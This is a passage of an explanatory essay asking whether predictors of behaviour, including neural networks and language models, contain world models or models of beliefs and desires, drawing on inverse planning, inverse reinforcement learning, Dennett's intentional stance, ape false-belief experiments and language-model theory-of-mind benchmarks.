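Here n is the *goal depth*, the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the *failure rate*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

For example, suppose an agent sends coupons to lapsed customers in world A, where P = 0.2. We offer it a choice between two goals for the next 100 coupons: at most k sales, or more than k. A perfect agent will aim for "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" when k reaches about 20. From the switch, we can infer that it has learned a probability of about 20 in 100. Each coupon counts as two sub-goals, sending it and getting the required result, and the initial choice adds one more, so n is 201. For a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.04. If δ is 0.75, so that the agent may have only a quarter of the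 best possible chance of success, the bound rises only to 0.08.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

The result changes when all goals are immediate. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve with its next step, its choices put no limits on P. If the agent wants an immediate sale to a lapsed customer in world A, it should send a coupon, because 20% is more than 10%, but it should also send one if the figures are 90% and 5%. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely any action is to succeed. An agent can therefore be perfect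 at immediate goals without containing a model of its environment in this sense.

### Is a predictor of the next action like this?

A network that predicts what a person will do next seems to be in the same position. Its training rewards one immediate output at a time, and it has no plans to carry out, so one might conclude that it needs no model of the person either.

The comparison works for a network that only has to name the most likely action. For a customer with a coupon, it should answer "won't buy" whether the true probability of buying is 20% or 2%. But these predictors give probabilities, and training with the negative log-likelihood penalises errors in them. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate approximation of the next-step probabilities as a world model. A good predictor of people's next actions gives something close to this directly, at least for the conditions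 in its training data. If its descriptions include everything relevant, we can also feed each prediction back into it to simulate a longer sequence of actions.

The theorems on goals also don't cover pure predictors, because they are about how the environment responds to what an agent does. Ana doesn't know what the network predicts, so its output has no effect on which fridge she opens. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that the network has a model of her, but they give no reason to think it lacks one either. Even for a short-sighted agent, the theorem shows only that a model is unnecessary. The Othello network was trained only to predict the next move, and it formed a model of the board anyway.

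The earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt is more relevant because it applies to prediction. The causal knowledge a predictor needs depends on the range of conditions under which it succeeds, even if it predicts only the next action. A predictor needs no causal model to be accurate only under the shop's old policy, but it needs one to stay accurate under every possible policy. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment.

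A follow-up shows that the result depends heavily on how goals are defined. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two assumptions from the theorem on distant goals: that the agent never acts at random, and that it sees the full state of its environment. Agents that randomise must still have learned the probabilities, provided δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could choose between the two goals by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing about the probabilities. The paper also shows that agents that don't randomise need to master far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

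Surprisingly, an agent that succeeds at the goals must know how the hidden states change, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent must know which goal is more likely to be met, although it may never find out whether it was. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. If every state looks the same, an agent could then be perfect without knowing anything about the hidden states.

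People's beliefs and desires are hidden in this way. A predictor is trained to predict which fridge Ana opens, and her belief about the lunch never appears in the data. The theorem on hidden states therefore gives no reason to expect a predictor to represent her belief, even if its predictions are excellent.

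## Predicting from beliefs and goals

Some psychologists build variables for belief and desire into a predictor by hand. Their models show what a network would have to learn before we could say it has an agent model.

An agent model has variables for belief and desire, and it needs a rule that turns the two into an action. It usually also has a rule for how beliefs change with what the person sees or hears. Neither variable determines an action by itself. If Ana thinks that her lunch is in the blue fridge and a cake is in the green one, we can't say where she will go until we know which food she wants. Psychologists who study apes and infants have found that an agent model can be hard to tell apart from a behaviour rule, which has neither variable.

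### Inverse planning

A rule that predicts actions from beliefs and desires can also work in reverse, to infer what someone wants from what they did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this to vision, which has to infer the scene that produced an image.

Suppose Ana believes that her lunch is in the blue fridge and the cake in the green one. Before she moves, we give a probability of 0.8 to her wanting lunch and 0.2 to her wanting cake. To get from wants to actions, Baker and colleagues use the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities, with one addition:

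p(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / Σ exp(β × value of each action).

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a high β the person almost always picks the better option. Suppose the fridge with what Ana wants has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 0. With β = 2, she opens the better one with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88.

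She opens the green fridge. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possible want by the chance that it would have led her there, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| What Ana wants | Before | Chance of opening green | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.35 |
| Cake | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.65 |

We can now run the rule forwards again. If Ana wants the same thing tomorrow, she will open the green fridge with probability 0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.12 ≈ 0.61, up from 0.27 before we saw her choose.

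Now suppose that the colleague tells her overnight that he has swapped the lunch and the cake. If we change only her belief, the model gives the blue fridge a probability of 0.61, although the one choice it has learned from was green. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already used an early version of the method to predict what an agent would do in new situations or under changed constraints. Economists took a similar approach when they responded to Lucas with models built from tastes and technology. Both approaches assume that wants stay the same when circumstances change, and their predictions fail if they don't.

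We often don't know what someone believes, either. Suppose there is a 10% chance, whatever Ana wants, that she has mixed up which fridge holds the lunch and which holds the cake. If she opens the green fridge, she may want cake, or she might want lunch and be confused about the fridges. The probability that she wants cake rises only to 0.51, and the probability that she is confused rises from 0.10 to 0.23. We have to infer her belief and her desire together, because the more likely one explanation is, the less we need the other to account for what she did.

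### How well it matches people's judgements

Baker and colleagues tested whether people interpret each other in this way. In their 2009 experiments, volunteers watched a moving dot, described as an alien, in a maze with three possible goals, and rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the alien went the long way round the wall, it probably wasn't heading for goal B, because the gap would have been a shortcut to it. People then rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the alien's latest steps fitted both equally well. Inverse planning predicted this, but a simple rule based only on the latest step did not.

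Over all the mazes, though, the two performed almost equally well. The best inverse planning model correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, and the latest-step rule at 0.96. When people judged the goals in hindsight, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.91. The difference was large only in a third experiment, where people saw an alien's earlier routes and predicted its path from a new starting point. There the best model's correlation was 0.96 and the latest-step rule's was 0.54.

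The best model in the first two experiments allowed the alien to change its mind, while the best model in the third allowed for a stop along the way. A model with a single fixed goal scored −0.03 in the third experiment. Inverse planning therefore needs a good choice of possible goals, which the method doesn't supply.

These aliens could see the whole maze, so the models needed no variable for belief. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues added one in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and turns back to the Korean one. Observers explained his walk by concluding that he liked Mexican food best and had mistakenly expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building.

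The model reaches the same conclusion in three steps. It works out what the student can see from each position, updates his beliefs accordingly, and gives each possible step a probability based on his beliefs, his tastes and the effort of walking. Bayes' rule then runs all this backwards. Baker and colleagues compared the model with two cut-down versions and with a rule based on motion cues, such as "he wants what he walks towards". In a second experiment, people had to work out where three food carts were from the way someone searched for them. The correlations with people's judgements were:

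| Judgement | Full model | Without false beliefs | Without the effort of walking | Motion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What he wants | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| What he believed | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Where the carts are | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs also made the model worse at judging desires, as expected if people infer the two together. But the model based on motion cues judged beliefs as well as the full model did. It was also a weak baseline, a weighted sum with ten weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second, fitted separately to each. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, which models how people infer someone's state of mind from traces such as a chewed pencil, also reports outperforming a simple cue-based account. A network with millions of parameters could learn much subtler cues, so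 these results are weak evidence about the limits of pattern matching.

The correlations also measure agreement with observers' judgments. The aliens and the student were animations with no beliefs or wishes, so those judgments couldn't be checked for accuracy. The experiments are good evidence that people interpret others with something like an agent model, but they don't test whether that model is true of real people.

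In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that brains are built from the start to model the world and choose actions rationally, and doubts that learning predictive patterns from data is the best way to build a machine that does this. The success of hand-built models shows that such a design works, but it doesn't rule out that training can also produce a model, as it did in the Othello network.

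### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists came to a similar problem through reinforcement learning, in which a programmer chooses a *reward function* that gives each state of the world a score. The system then learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every state, that earns a high total score. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the policy.

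They assume that the person acts optimally and that we know where each action leads. In every state s, the action a* that the person takes must then have prospects at least as good as any alternative a:

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

P is the probability that an action leads to the next state s′. V is the total reward the person can expect from s′ if they keep acting as observed, with later rewards counting for less. Since V depends on the unknown rewards, each comparison rules out some reward functions.

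Many sets of scores meet the condition. If Ana always takes her lunch when she could have had the cake, the condition requires only that lunch be worth at least as much to her as cake. Scores of 1 for lunch and 0 for cake fit, and so do 5 and 4. Scores of 0 and 0 fit too, because someone who doesn't care what she eats makes no mistake by eating lunch every day.

To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggest taking the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, Ana's lunch gets 1 and the cake gets −1. This answer is definite, but nothing Ana did shows that she dislikes cake. And if she opens the green fridge even once in the same situation, the lunch and the cake must have equal scores, because the method assumes she always chooses perfectly.

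In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir instead combine prior knowledge with the observed actions to get a probability for each possible reward function. The table for Ana's lunch and cake does nearly the same thing.

A reward function may still be useful when a policy is not. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as a compact statement of preferences that can transfer to another agent, even one whose situation includes some additional states. If the office buys a yellow fridge and Ana's lunch ends up in it, a copy of her old policy has no entry for a yellow fridge, but a model that represents her goal of getting lunch can predict where she will go.

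### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

All these methods assume something about how well people choose. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that some assumption about the relation between reward and behaviour is unavoidable. In the worked example, the inference depends heavily on this assumption. If we replace β = 2 with β = −2, so that Ana usually picks the worse option, seeing her open the green fridge lowers the probability that she wants cake from 0.2 to 0.03.

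Without further assumptions, watching her for longer can't reveal how rational she is, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. An account of the person is a pair (p, R), and it fits if p(R) equals the policy π that the person follows. They assume that we already know π completely, so more watching would add nothing.

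Suppose Ana goes to the fridge with her lunch on calm days and to the wrong one on hectic days. At least five accounts fit:

| Account | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Her lunch | Well on calm days, badly on hectic ones |
| Reversed | To avoid her lunch | Badly on calm days, well on hectic ones |
| Flawless | To do exactly what she does | Always well |
| Perverse | To avoid doing exactly what she does | Always badly |
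| Indifferent | Nothing | By following a fixed rule for each kind of day |

Any reward function fits any policy π, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. Asking Ana what she wants doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour. On the reversed account, she misdescribes her wishes just as she fails to fulfil them.

Simplicity can't single out the ordinary account, although that account seems simpler than its rivals and scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and rewards. Any account that fits already contains the policy, because running its planner on its rewards gives π. The flawless, perverse and indifferent accounts need only π and a few short instructions, such as "give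 a reward of 1 for whatever π does", so they are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. The reversed account is only two minus signs longer than the ordinary one, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary account is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must contain a lot of detail about which actions are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person, so the policy alone may not determine them.

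The theorem shows that we can't tell from Ana's behaviour which part of the calculation behind it to call her desire, or whether she is for or against the thing that part stands for. A good predictor of Ana may still need a variable that works like a desire. The shortest program for her policy might itself calculate what someone who wants lunch would do. The indifferent account could then run that same calculation, but label it "planner" and leave "reward" empty.

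This may not matter for prediction. If the record is limited, a bare list of her past actions fails when the yellow fridge arrives, but the ordinary and reversed accounts both correctly predict that she will go to it on a calm day. The difference between the two accounts becomes serious when someone wants to act on her behalf, because an assistant that relies on the reversed account will hide her lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if every reward function remains possible, any course of action could be at least half as bad as the worst available mistake.

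People still often agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of belief centres on such an assumption. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, which will do what serves its desires given its beliefs. Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that this description is warranted when it gives good predictions with little effort.

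His standard for a real pattern resembles minimum description length. The stripes in an image of 900 dots are a real pattern if a message that describes the stripes and lists the dots that don't fit is shorter than one that lists every dot. We can also leave out the exceptions and expect a certain number of errors.

Predicting from beliefs and goals can take far less calculation than predicting from physical details. Dennett imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. We could predict its next move by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out the best move for white. The second method will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but a person can do it in their head. Similarly, we can easily predict that someone will duck when we throw a brick at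 them, but it would be hopeless to try by tracing signals through their nerves. By contrast, Dennett points out that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see in what people do.

On this view, Ana believes that her lunch is in the blue fridge if treating her as believing it is part of the best way to predict her actions without much computation. A realist will object that this confuses a useful description with the facts. Jerry Fodor, the realist whom Dennett has most in mind, held that beliefs are structures in the brain, and that talk of beliefs works because it tracks those structures despite some noise. If Ana's brain contained no such structures, it would be hard to explain why attributing beliefs to her helps predict what she does.

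Dennett replies that order can have other sources. The shape of a bird's wing follows aerodynamic principles that aren't written down anywhere in the bird. He also makes striped images by adding noise to clean stripes and by sharpening blurry clusters of dots, and the same short description fits both kinds of image. These examples counter the claim that only structures like Fodor's could explain why predictions from beliefs and goals succeed. They don't show that the brain lacks such structures, and Dennett says only that Fodor's realism goes further than the evidence.

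The objection is harder to answer when two descriptions compete. Dennett imagines two observers who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. Each predicts her well overall, but they disagree about some important decisions, and each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which beliefs are really hers. Many people will find that hard to accept about their own beliefs, but it follows from his standard, and a realist who rejects it has to say what the further fact is.

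The standard alone doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. It favours the ordinary account of Ana over a long list of her actions, but the reversed account is just as simple and predicts just as well. The intentional stance excludes the reversed account by assuming that people are mostly rational. That is sensible, but it is one of the normative assumptions that behaviour can't establish.

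### What it means to say that a predictor models minds

The claim that a predictor "really" models minds conflates a claim about the predictor with a claim about people. The intentional stance may justify us in describing Ana as an agent, but a network could still predict her using habits or behaviour rules. The availability of an agent description is also not enough to show that the network models minds, because any joint process can be described as a set of interacting agents.

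To show that the network itself has an agent model, researchers would need to find variables in its activations that function as a person's beliefs and desires. A demanding test is to edit the belief variable and check that the effect on the prediction depends on the desire. Suppose Ana believes the lunch is in the blue fridge and the cake is in the green one, and researchers edit the belief variable to swap the two. The prediction should change from blue to green if she wants lunch, and from green to blue if she wants cake. A variable that always pushed the prediction towards green would represent the fridge rather than her belief about what is in it.

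Even if a network passed, we would still have to decide whether its other variable means "wants cake" or "wants to avoid cake", because reversing both Ana's goal and how she acts on it leaves every prediction the same. We would choose "wants cake" because we assume Ana is mostly rational.

Whether the network would then be modelling something real in Ana depends on what beliefs are. Dennett thinks it is enough for the variables to capture the pattern in what she does. Fodor thinks they must also correspond to structures in her brain, and would otherwise be a useful fiction. Both agree that we can predict people very well by describing them in terms of beliefs and desires, so records of Ana's choices can't show which view is right.

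## Telling a belief attribution from a rule about behaviour

In the fridge example, predictor (c) works out what Ana believes about her lunch, and predictor (d) applies the rule that she goes where she last saw it. Their predictions matched in all four cases. Comparative psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about whether apes predict behaviour in the first way or the second.

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute unobservable mental states to oneself and others. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videos of a person with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and she usually picked the photograph that showed the solution. She may have understood what the person wanted, or may have just learned that sticks go with out-of-reach bananas. Dennett responded that such tests must be new to the animal, because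 a habit rewarded in the past can look like insight into someone's mind. Tauzin (2025) still holds ape research to that standard in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*.

### The logical problem

Novelty isn't enough, according to an objection that the psychologist Daniel Povinelli developed with Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn. It is known as the *logical problem*:

1. Nobody can observe a belief, so an animal that attributes one must do so because of something it can observe, such as which way someone was facing.
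2. From the belief, the animal predicts what the other will do.
3. A second animal could go straight from the same observation to the same prediction, without any idea of belief.

Any experiment that the first animal passes, the second passes too.

Suppose the colleague moves Ana's lunch to the green fridge while she is away, then leaves a note about it on her desk. If Ana reads the note and goes to the green fridge, the rule "where she last saw it" is wrong. But we can extend the rule to "where she last saw it or was told it is". It then takes a further case to defeat the extended rule:

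| The lunch moves to green while Ana is away, and... | What Ana believes | Where she last saw it | Where she last saw it or was told it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. She reads a note about the move | Green | Blue | Green |
| 6. The note is in Finnish, which she can't read | Blue | Blue | Green |
| 7. The note is from a colleague who always jokes | Blue | Blue | Green |

For case 6 we can add "in a language she has used before", and for case 7 "by someone whose notes have been right". None of these clauses mentions a belief. We can always add another, because some observable feature of the situation must have led to each new prediction the belief model makes.

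The belief model predicted the new cases correctly, whereas scientists had to add a clause to the rule after each failure. That is a good reason for a scientist to prefer the belief model as a theory of Ana, but a weaker reason to think that an ape or a network uses a belief model. The ape's or network's own rule may have contained all the clauses before any scientist thought of them.

### One variable or many rules

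Another reply to Povinelli is that a predictor needs fewer links if it represents beliefs. Suppose Ana can learn where her lunch is by watching, from a note, from a conversation or from a photo, and that what she learns affects five responses, including which fridge she opens, what she tells a friend, and whether an empty shelf surprises her. Linking each source directly to each response takes 4 × 5 = 20 rules. If the predictor instead links them all through a variable for where Ana thinks her lunch is, it needs only 4 + 5 = 9 links. With fifty sources and fifty responses, the numbers are 2,500 and 100.

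The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed that mind reading may be the use of a middle variable of this sort. The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined when the fact that such a variable reduces the number of rules needed counts as evidence that an animal has one. This fact alone is weak evidence that a large neural network has one, because the network has room for 2,500 rules.

A sceptic can also accept that the middle variable exists but deny that it represents a belief. The networks that Chang, Park and colleagues trained on random tables formed a hidden state that linked many inputs to many answers, and nobody would call that state a belief. But if the variable stays at "blue" after the lunch has moved, changes when Ana reads a note, and combines with her desires to produce an action, it is hard to say what a variable for her belief would do differently, and an agent model requires nothing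 more than a variable that behaves this way.

The two designs do differ in how they learn. Suppose the office introduces an app that shows people where their lunch is, and the new records show only that people who check the app open the fridge it names. A predictor with a middle variable can link the app to that variable and immediately predict what those people will tell a friend. A predictor with separate rules would need new records for each of the other four actions.

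### Apes and false beliefs

*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) tested the ability that case 4 requires. The researchers showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans short films and tracked where the animals looked. In one film, a man watches someone in a King Kong costume hide in one of two haystacks. Kong then moves to the other haystack, either while the man is watching or after he has left. Before the man returns, Kong leaves altogether. The man walks towards a point midway between the haystacks, and the film ends before he searches either.

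The design rules out several simple predictors. Earlier films had shown the man finding Kong once in each haystack, so habit favours neither. Tracking Kong's actual location doesn't favour either haystack, because Kong has gone. An ape also can't succeed in both versions by always looking at the first hiding place or always at the last, because the man sees Kong change haystacks in only one of them.

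Of the 40 apes, 30 looked at one of the haystacks during the man's approach, and 20 of those looked first at the one where he should have thought Kong was. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In a second experiment, Kong hid a stolen stone in one of two boxes. Of the 22 apes that looked at a box, 17 looked first at the one where the man should have thought the stone was. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in sixty. The two results aren't independent, since 29 apes took part in both experiments.

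Krupenye and colleagues concede that an ape could pass the test using rule (d), that people look for things where they last saw them, and that this rule could explain success in every false-belief test in which an object changes place. The films can be used to distinguish a belief model from habit and from knowledge of where the object is, but not from this rule, so the logical problem remains. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) found that apes as a group also behaved differently depending on whether the person they were helping had a true or false belief. This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to eye movements, though it doesn't exclude a rule about what people have seen.

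### The goggles test

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, one of the sceptics, proposed a test that Povinelli and Vonk later refined. An animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. Two people then each put on a pair, and the animal can beg either of them for food. It has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about how people with red or blue rims behave. To choose the person who can see, it has to apply its own experience of seeing to someone else.

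Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, tried two versions with chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned whether a mask was opaque or see-through. An experimenter then held the mask to her face and turned towards an object. If the chimpanzees had applied their own experience, they would have followed her "gaze" less often when they knew the mask was opaque. They looked towards the object in about 60% of trials either way. This is at most weak evidence that they couldn't make the inference, because Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow the turn of a head almost automatically, since a quick glance takes little effort and could reveal a danger such as a snake.

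The second version gave the chimpanzees more reason to think about what the experimenter could see. Two boxes held food, and she pulled the food away if she saw a hand reach in. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a lid of fly screen. The chimpanzees could see through the screen when the lid was open but not when it was closed, while the experimenter could see through it from her seat in both positions. Both lids therefore looked opaque to the chimpanzee when it chose a box.

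The 18 chimpanzees chose the box with the truly opaque lid about 56% of the time, or 13 to 14 choices out of 24, where guessing would give 12. They showed no such preference when the experimenter left the room. The effect is statistically significant but very small, and only six animals scored above 50% both with the fly screen and with an ordinary transparent lid. Choosing the opaque box also earned food, so the animals could have learned to prefer it during the test. Karg and colleagues found no improvement over the trials, but a little learning would be hard to detect with such a weak preference.

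In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggles test with the false-belief films. They gave 47 apes experience of a cloth barrier, which was opaque for 23 of them and see-through at close range for the other 24. The two barriers looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film. Kong hides an object in a box while a man watches, and the man ducks behind the barrier. Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it away. An ape that knows the barrier is opaque should expect the man to search the first box, while one that has seen through it should expect him to know that the object is gone.

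The main measure was

score = (time looking at first box − time looking at second box) / (total time looking at the boxes),

so an ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the second for one would score 0.33. Apes with experience of the opaque barrier looked significantly longer at the first box. The others showed no clear preference, and the difference between the groups was also significant. But 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box, and the box that apes looked at *first* did not differ between the groups, although first looks had supplied the main result in 2016.

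The simple version of rule (d) can't explain this difference, because the man's actions were the same for both groups. But Kano and colleagues construct a rule that can. Under this rule, people search in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight, and the ape judges whether the line was clear from what it has learned about any barrier in the way. An ape could learn that light gets through the cloth without thinking about what it is like to see. Kano and colleagues cite a study of chimpanzees gesturing to people in mirrors as evidence against this explanation, since a mirror lets someone see what isn't in their direct line of gaze.

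The extended rule requires much more than linking a visible cue to an action. An ape that uses it has to learn something about its own access to objects and apply that to another individual. The experiment is therefore better evidence that apes represent what others can see than that they represent what others believe.

### Tracking objects and tracking beliefs

The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill have proposed a mechanism that is more than a behaviour rule but less than a full understanding of belief. It records where someone last encountered an object, and keeps that record even after the object moves. This is enough to account for the results of every experiment with haystacks, boxes and barriers, but the mechanism should fail when someone is mistaken about which object they are seeing.

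Suppose Ana has a lunchbox that is red on one side and white on the other, but she has noticed only the red side. She puts it in the blue fridge and leaves. While she is away, a colleague takes it out and turns it round. When she comes back, she sees him put what looks like somebody else's white box into the green fridge. The simple mechanism predicts that she will go to the green fridge, because that is where she last saw the lunchbox. But Ana thinks her red box is still in the blue fridge, so she will go there. Kano and colleagues regard mistakes about identity as an important next test for apes. Even this test still has the logical problem, because a rule could refer to the last place where Ana saw something that *looked* like her lunchbox.

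### How well the animal results hold up

The ape films copied a design that Victoria Southgate and colleagues had used with two-year-olds in 2007, and attempts to repeat the work with children have gone badly. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, a team that included two of the original researchers showed the original films to 160 toddlers. Only about half looked towards the place where the person was about to act, even when they could predict the action without considering her beliefs. Researchers can't use a film to learn how children predict actions if it doesn't prompt them to make predictions.

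A larger project used simpler situations, in which a person either knew or didn't know where something was. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found that the looks of 703 adults clearly differed depending on whether the person knew, but those of 521 toddlers did not, although toddlers had anticipated simple goal-directed actions in pilot studies. Most toddlers soon come to understand ignorance, so a null result on a test like this may reflect the test's limitations as much as a lack of understanding.

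The evidence from animals is mixed too. Kano and colleagues reproduced their 2016 looking-time result in 11 apes that had not seen the same version before. But in both experiments of *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, chimpanzees failed to use their opponents' preferences. This matters because an agent model needs desires as well as beliefs. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* also reports a negative result, on a problem like the goggles test.

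Halina (2021) argues that different types of replication have different benefits. Repeating the haystack film with new apes would help establish that the effect is real, but it wouldn't show whether apes attribute a belief to the man or use rule (d). Testing that requires changing how the man comes to know things.

### False-belief questions for language models

Dennett's demand for novelty is especially hard to meet with a language model, because the model's training text contains many stories about people who act on false beliefs and may include the psychology papers that describe the tests.

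Michal Kosinski drew wide attention to the question in 2023 and published the final version of his study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, in 2024. In one type of story, a bag contains popcorn but has a label that reads "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside and reads the label. The model has to predict what she thinks is in it. Kosinski wrote 40 such tasks, each with eight versions. In some versions the character knew the truth, so a model couldn't pass by always naming the false option. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions correctly. The oldest models solved none of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-old children.

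Tomer Ullman had already replied to the first version in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would think it held chocolate. The model made similar mistakes when a friend had told Sam about the popcorn, and even when she had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score.

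These wrong answers are good evidence that GPT-3.5 was using something like the rule "people believe the label" where it didn't apply. But GPT-3.5 may still have had a variable for Sam's belief and set it wrongly because it didn't account for people being able to see through clear plastic. A model of beliefs needs much ordinary knowledge about bags, labels and eyesight, and a gap in that knowledge can produce the same wrong answer as having no model. Asking separately whether Sam can see the popcorn would help distinguish these two explanations.

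Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested a wider range of models and tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). They found some ability, but it was not robust, and they concluded that the models often relied on *shortcuts*, regularities in a dataset that let a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture.

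Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people on standard false-belief questions but badly on questions about *faux pas*, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. Llama 2 did better than people on the *faux pas* questions. When the team varied the stories and the questions, the order reversed. Llama 2 had tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. GPT-4 could tell whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, but had tended not to commit to an answer.

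### Acting on what someone knows

Language models in 2024 could often state what someone believed but were poor at using this to predict what that person would do. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues tested models on very short stories. In one, Mary takes a can of crisps to the checkout, and the crisps inside have gone mouldy. GPT-4o almost always recognised that the character in such a story didn't know about the problem. But when asked what the character would do next, such as pay for the crisps or report the mould, it was right in only about half the stories. When the stories continued with the character acting unaware, as when Mary pays, and GPT-4o was asked whether this was reasonable, its accuracy was about 15%.

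The model could state what Mary knew, but its prediction of what she would do often didn't depend on this information. For a predictor of human action, that failure matters more than a wrong answer about belief would. Reminding the model of its own answer about what Mary knew improved its predictions considerably, so it was at least partly failing to use information it had. Someone who tested only whether the model could say what Mary knew would have credited it with an ability it didn't reliably apply to predicting actions.

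A further step is to act on the prediction. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a player who predicts rock but doesn't play paper gains nothing from the prediction. Matthew Riemer and colleagues, in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), call the ability to predict others' behaviour *literal* theory of mind and the ability to respond well to it *functional* theory of mind. The open models they tested could predict a partner well and still respond poorly, even when the partner followed a very simple strategy. *Agentic Large Language Models* also discusses this gap.

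Better general reasoning didn't automatically close the gap. Andrei Lupu and colleagues (2025) tested models on Decrypto, a game in which players give clues that a teammate can decode but an eavesdropper can't. Leading reasoning models of the time did worse than older models on versions of classic psychology experiments set within the game. Models have improved a great deal since then, so none of these scores reliably indicates what the best systems of late 2026 can do. The test designs are still useful because they separate abilities that a false-belief question measures together.

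Tests that require action are no safer from rival explanations, as a recent dispute about bonobos illustrates. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, studied whether bonobos would point out hidden food to a person who could give it to them. In some trials the person had seen where the food was hidden, and in others a screen had blocked their view. The study included only three bonobos, and the researcher Catherine Crockford said in a Michigan Public report (2025) that at least two of them communicated more when the person did not know where the food was.

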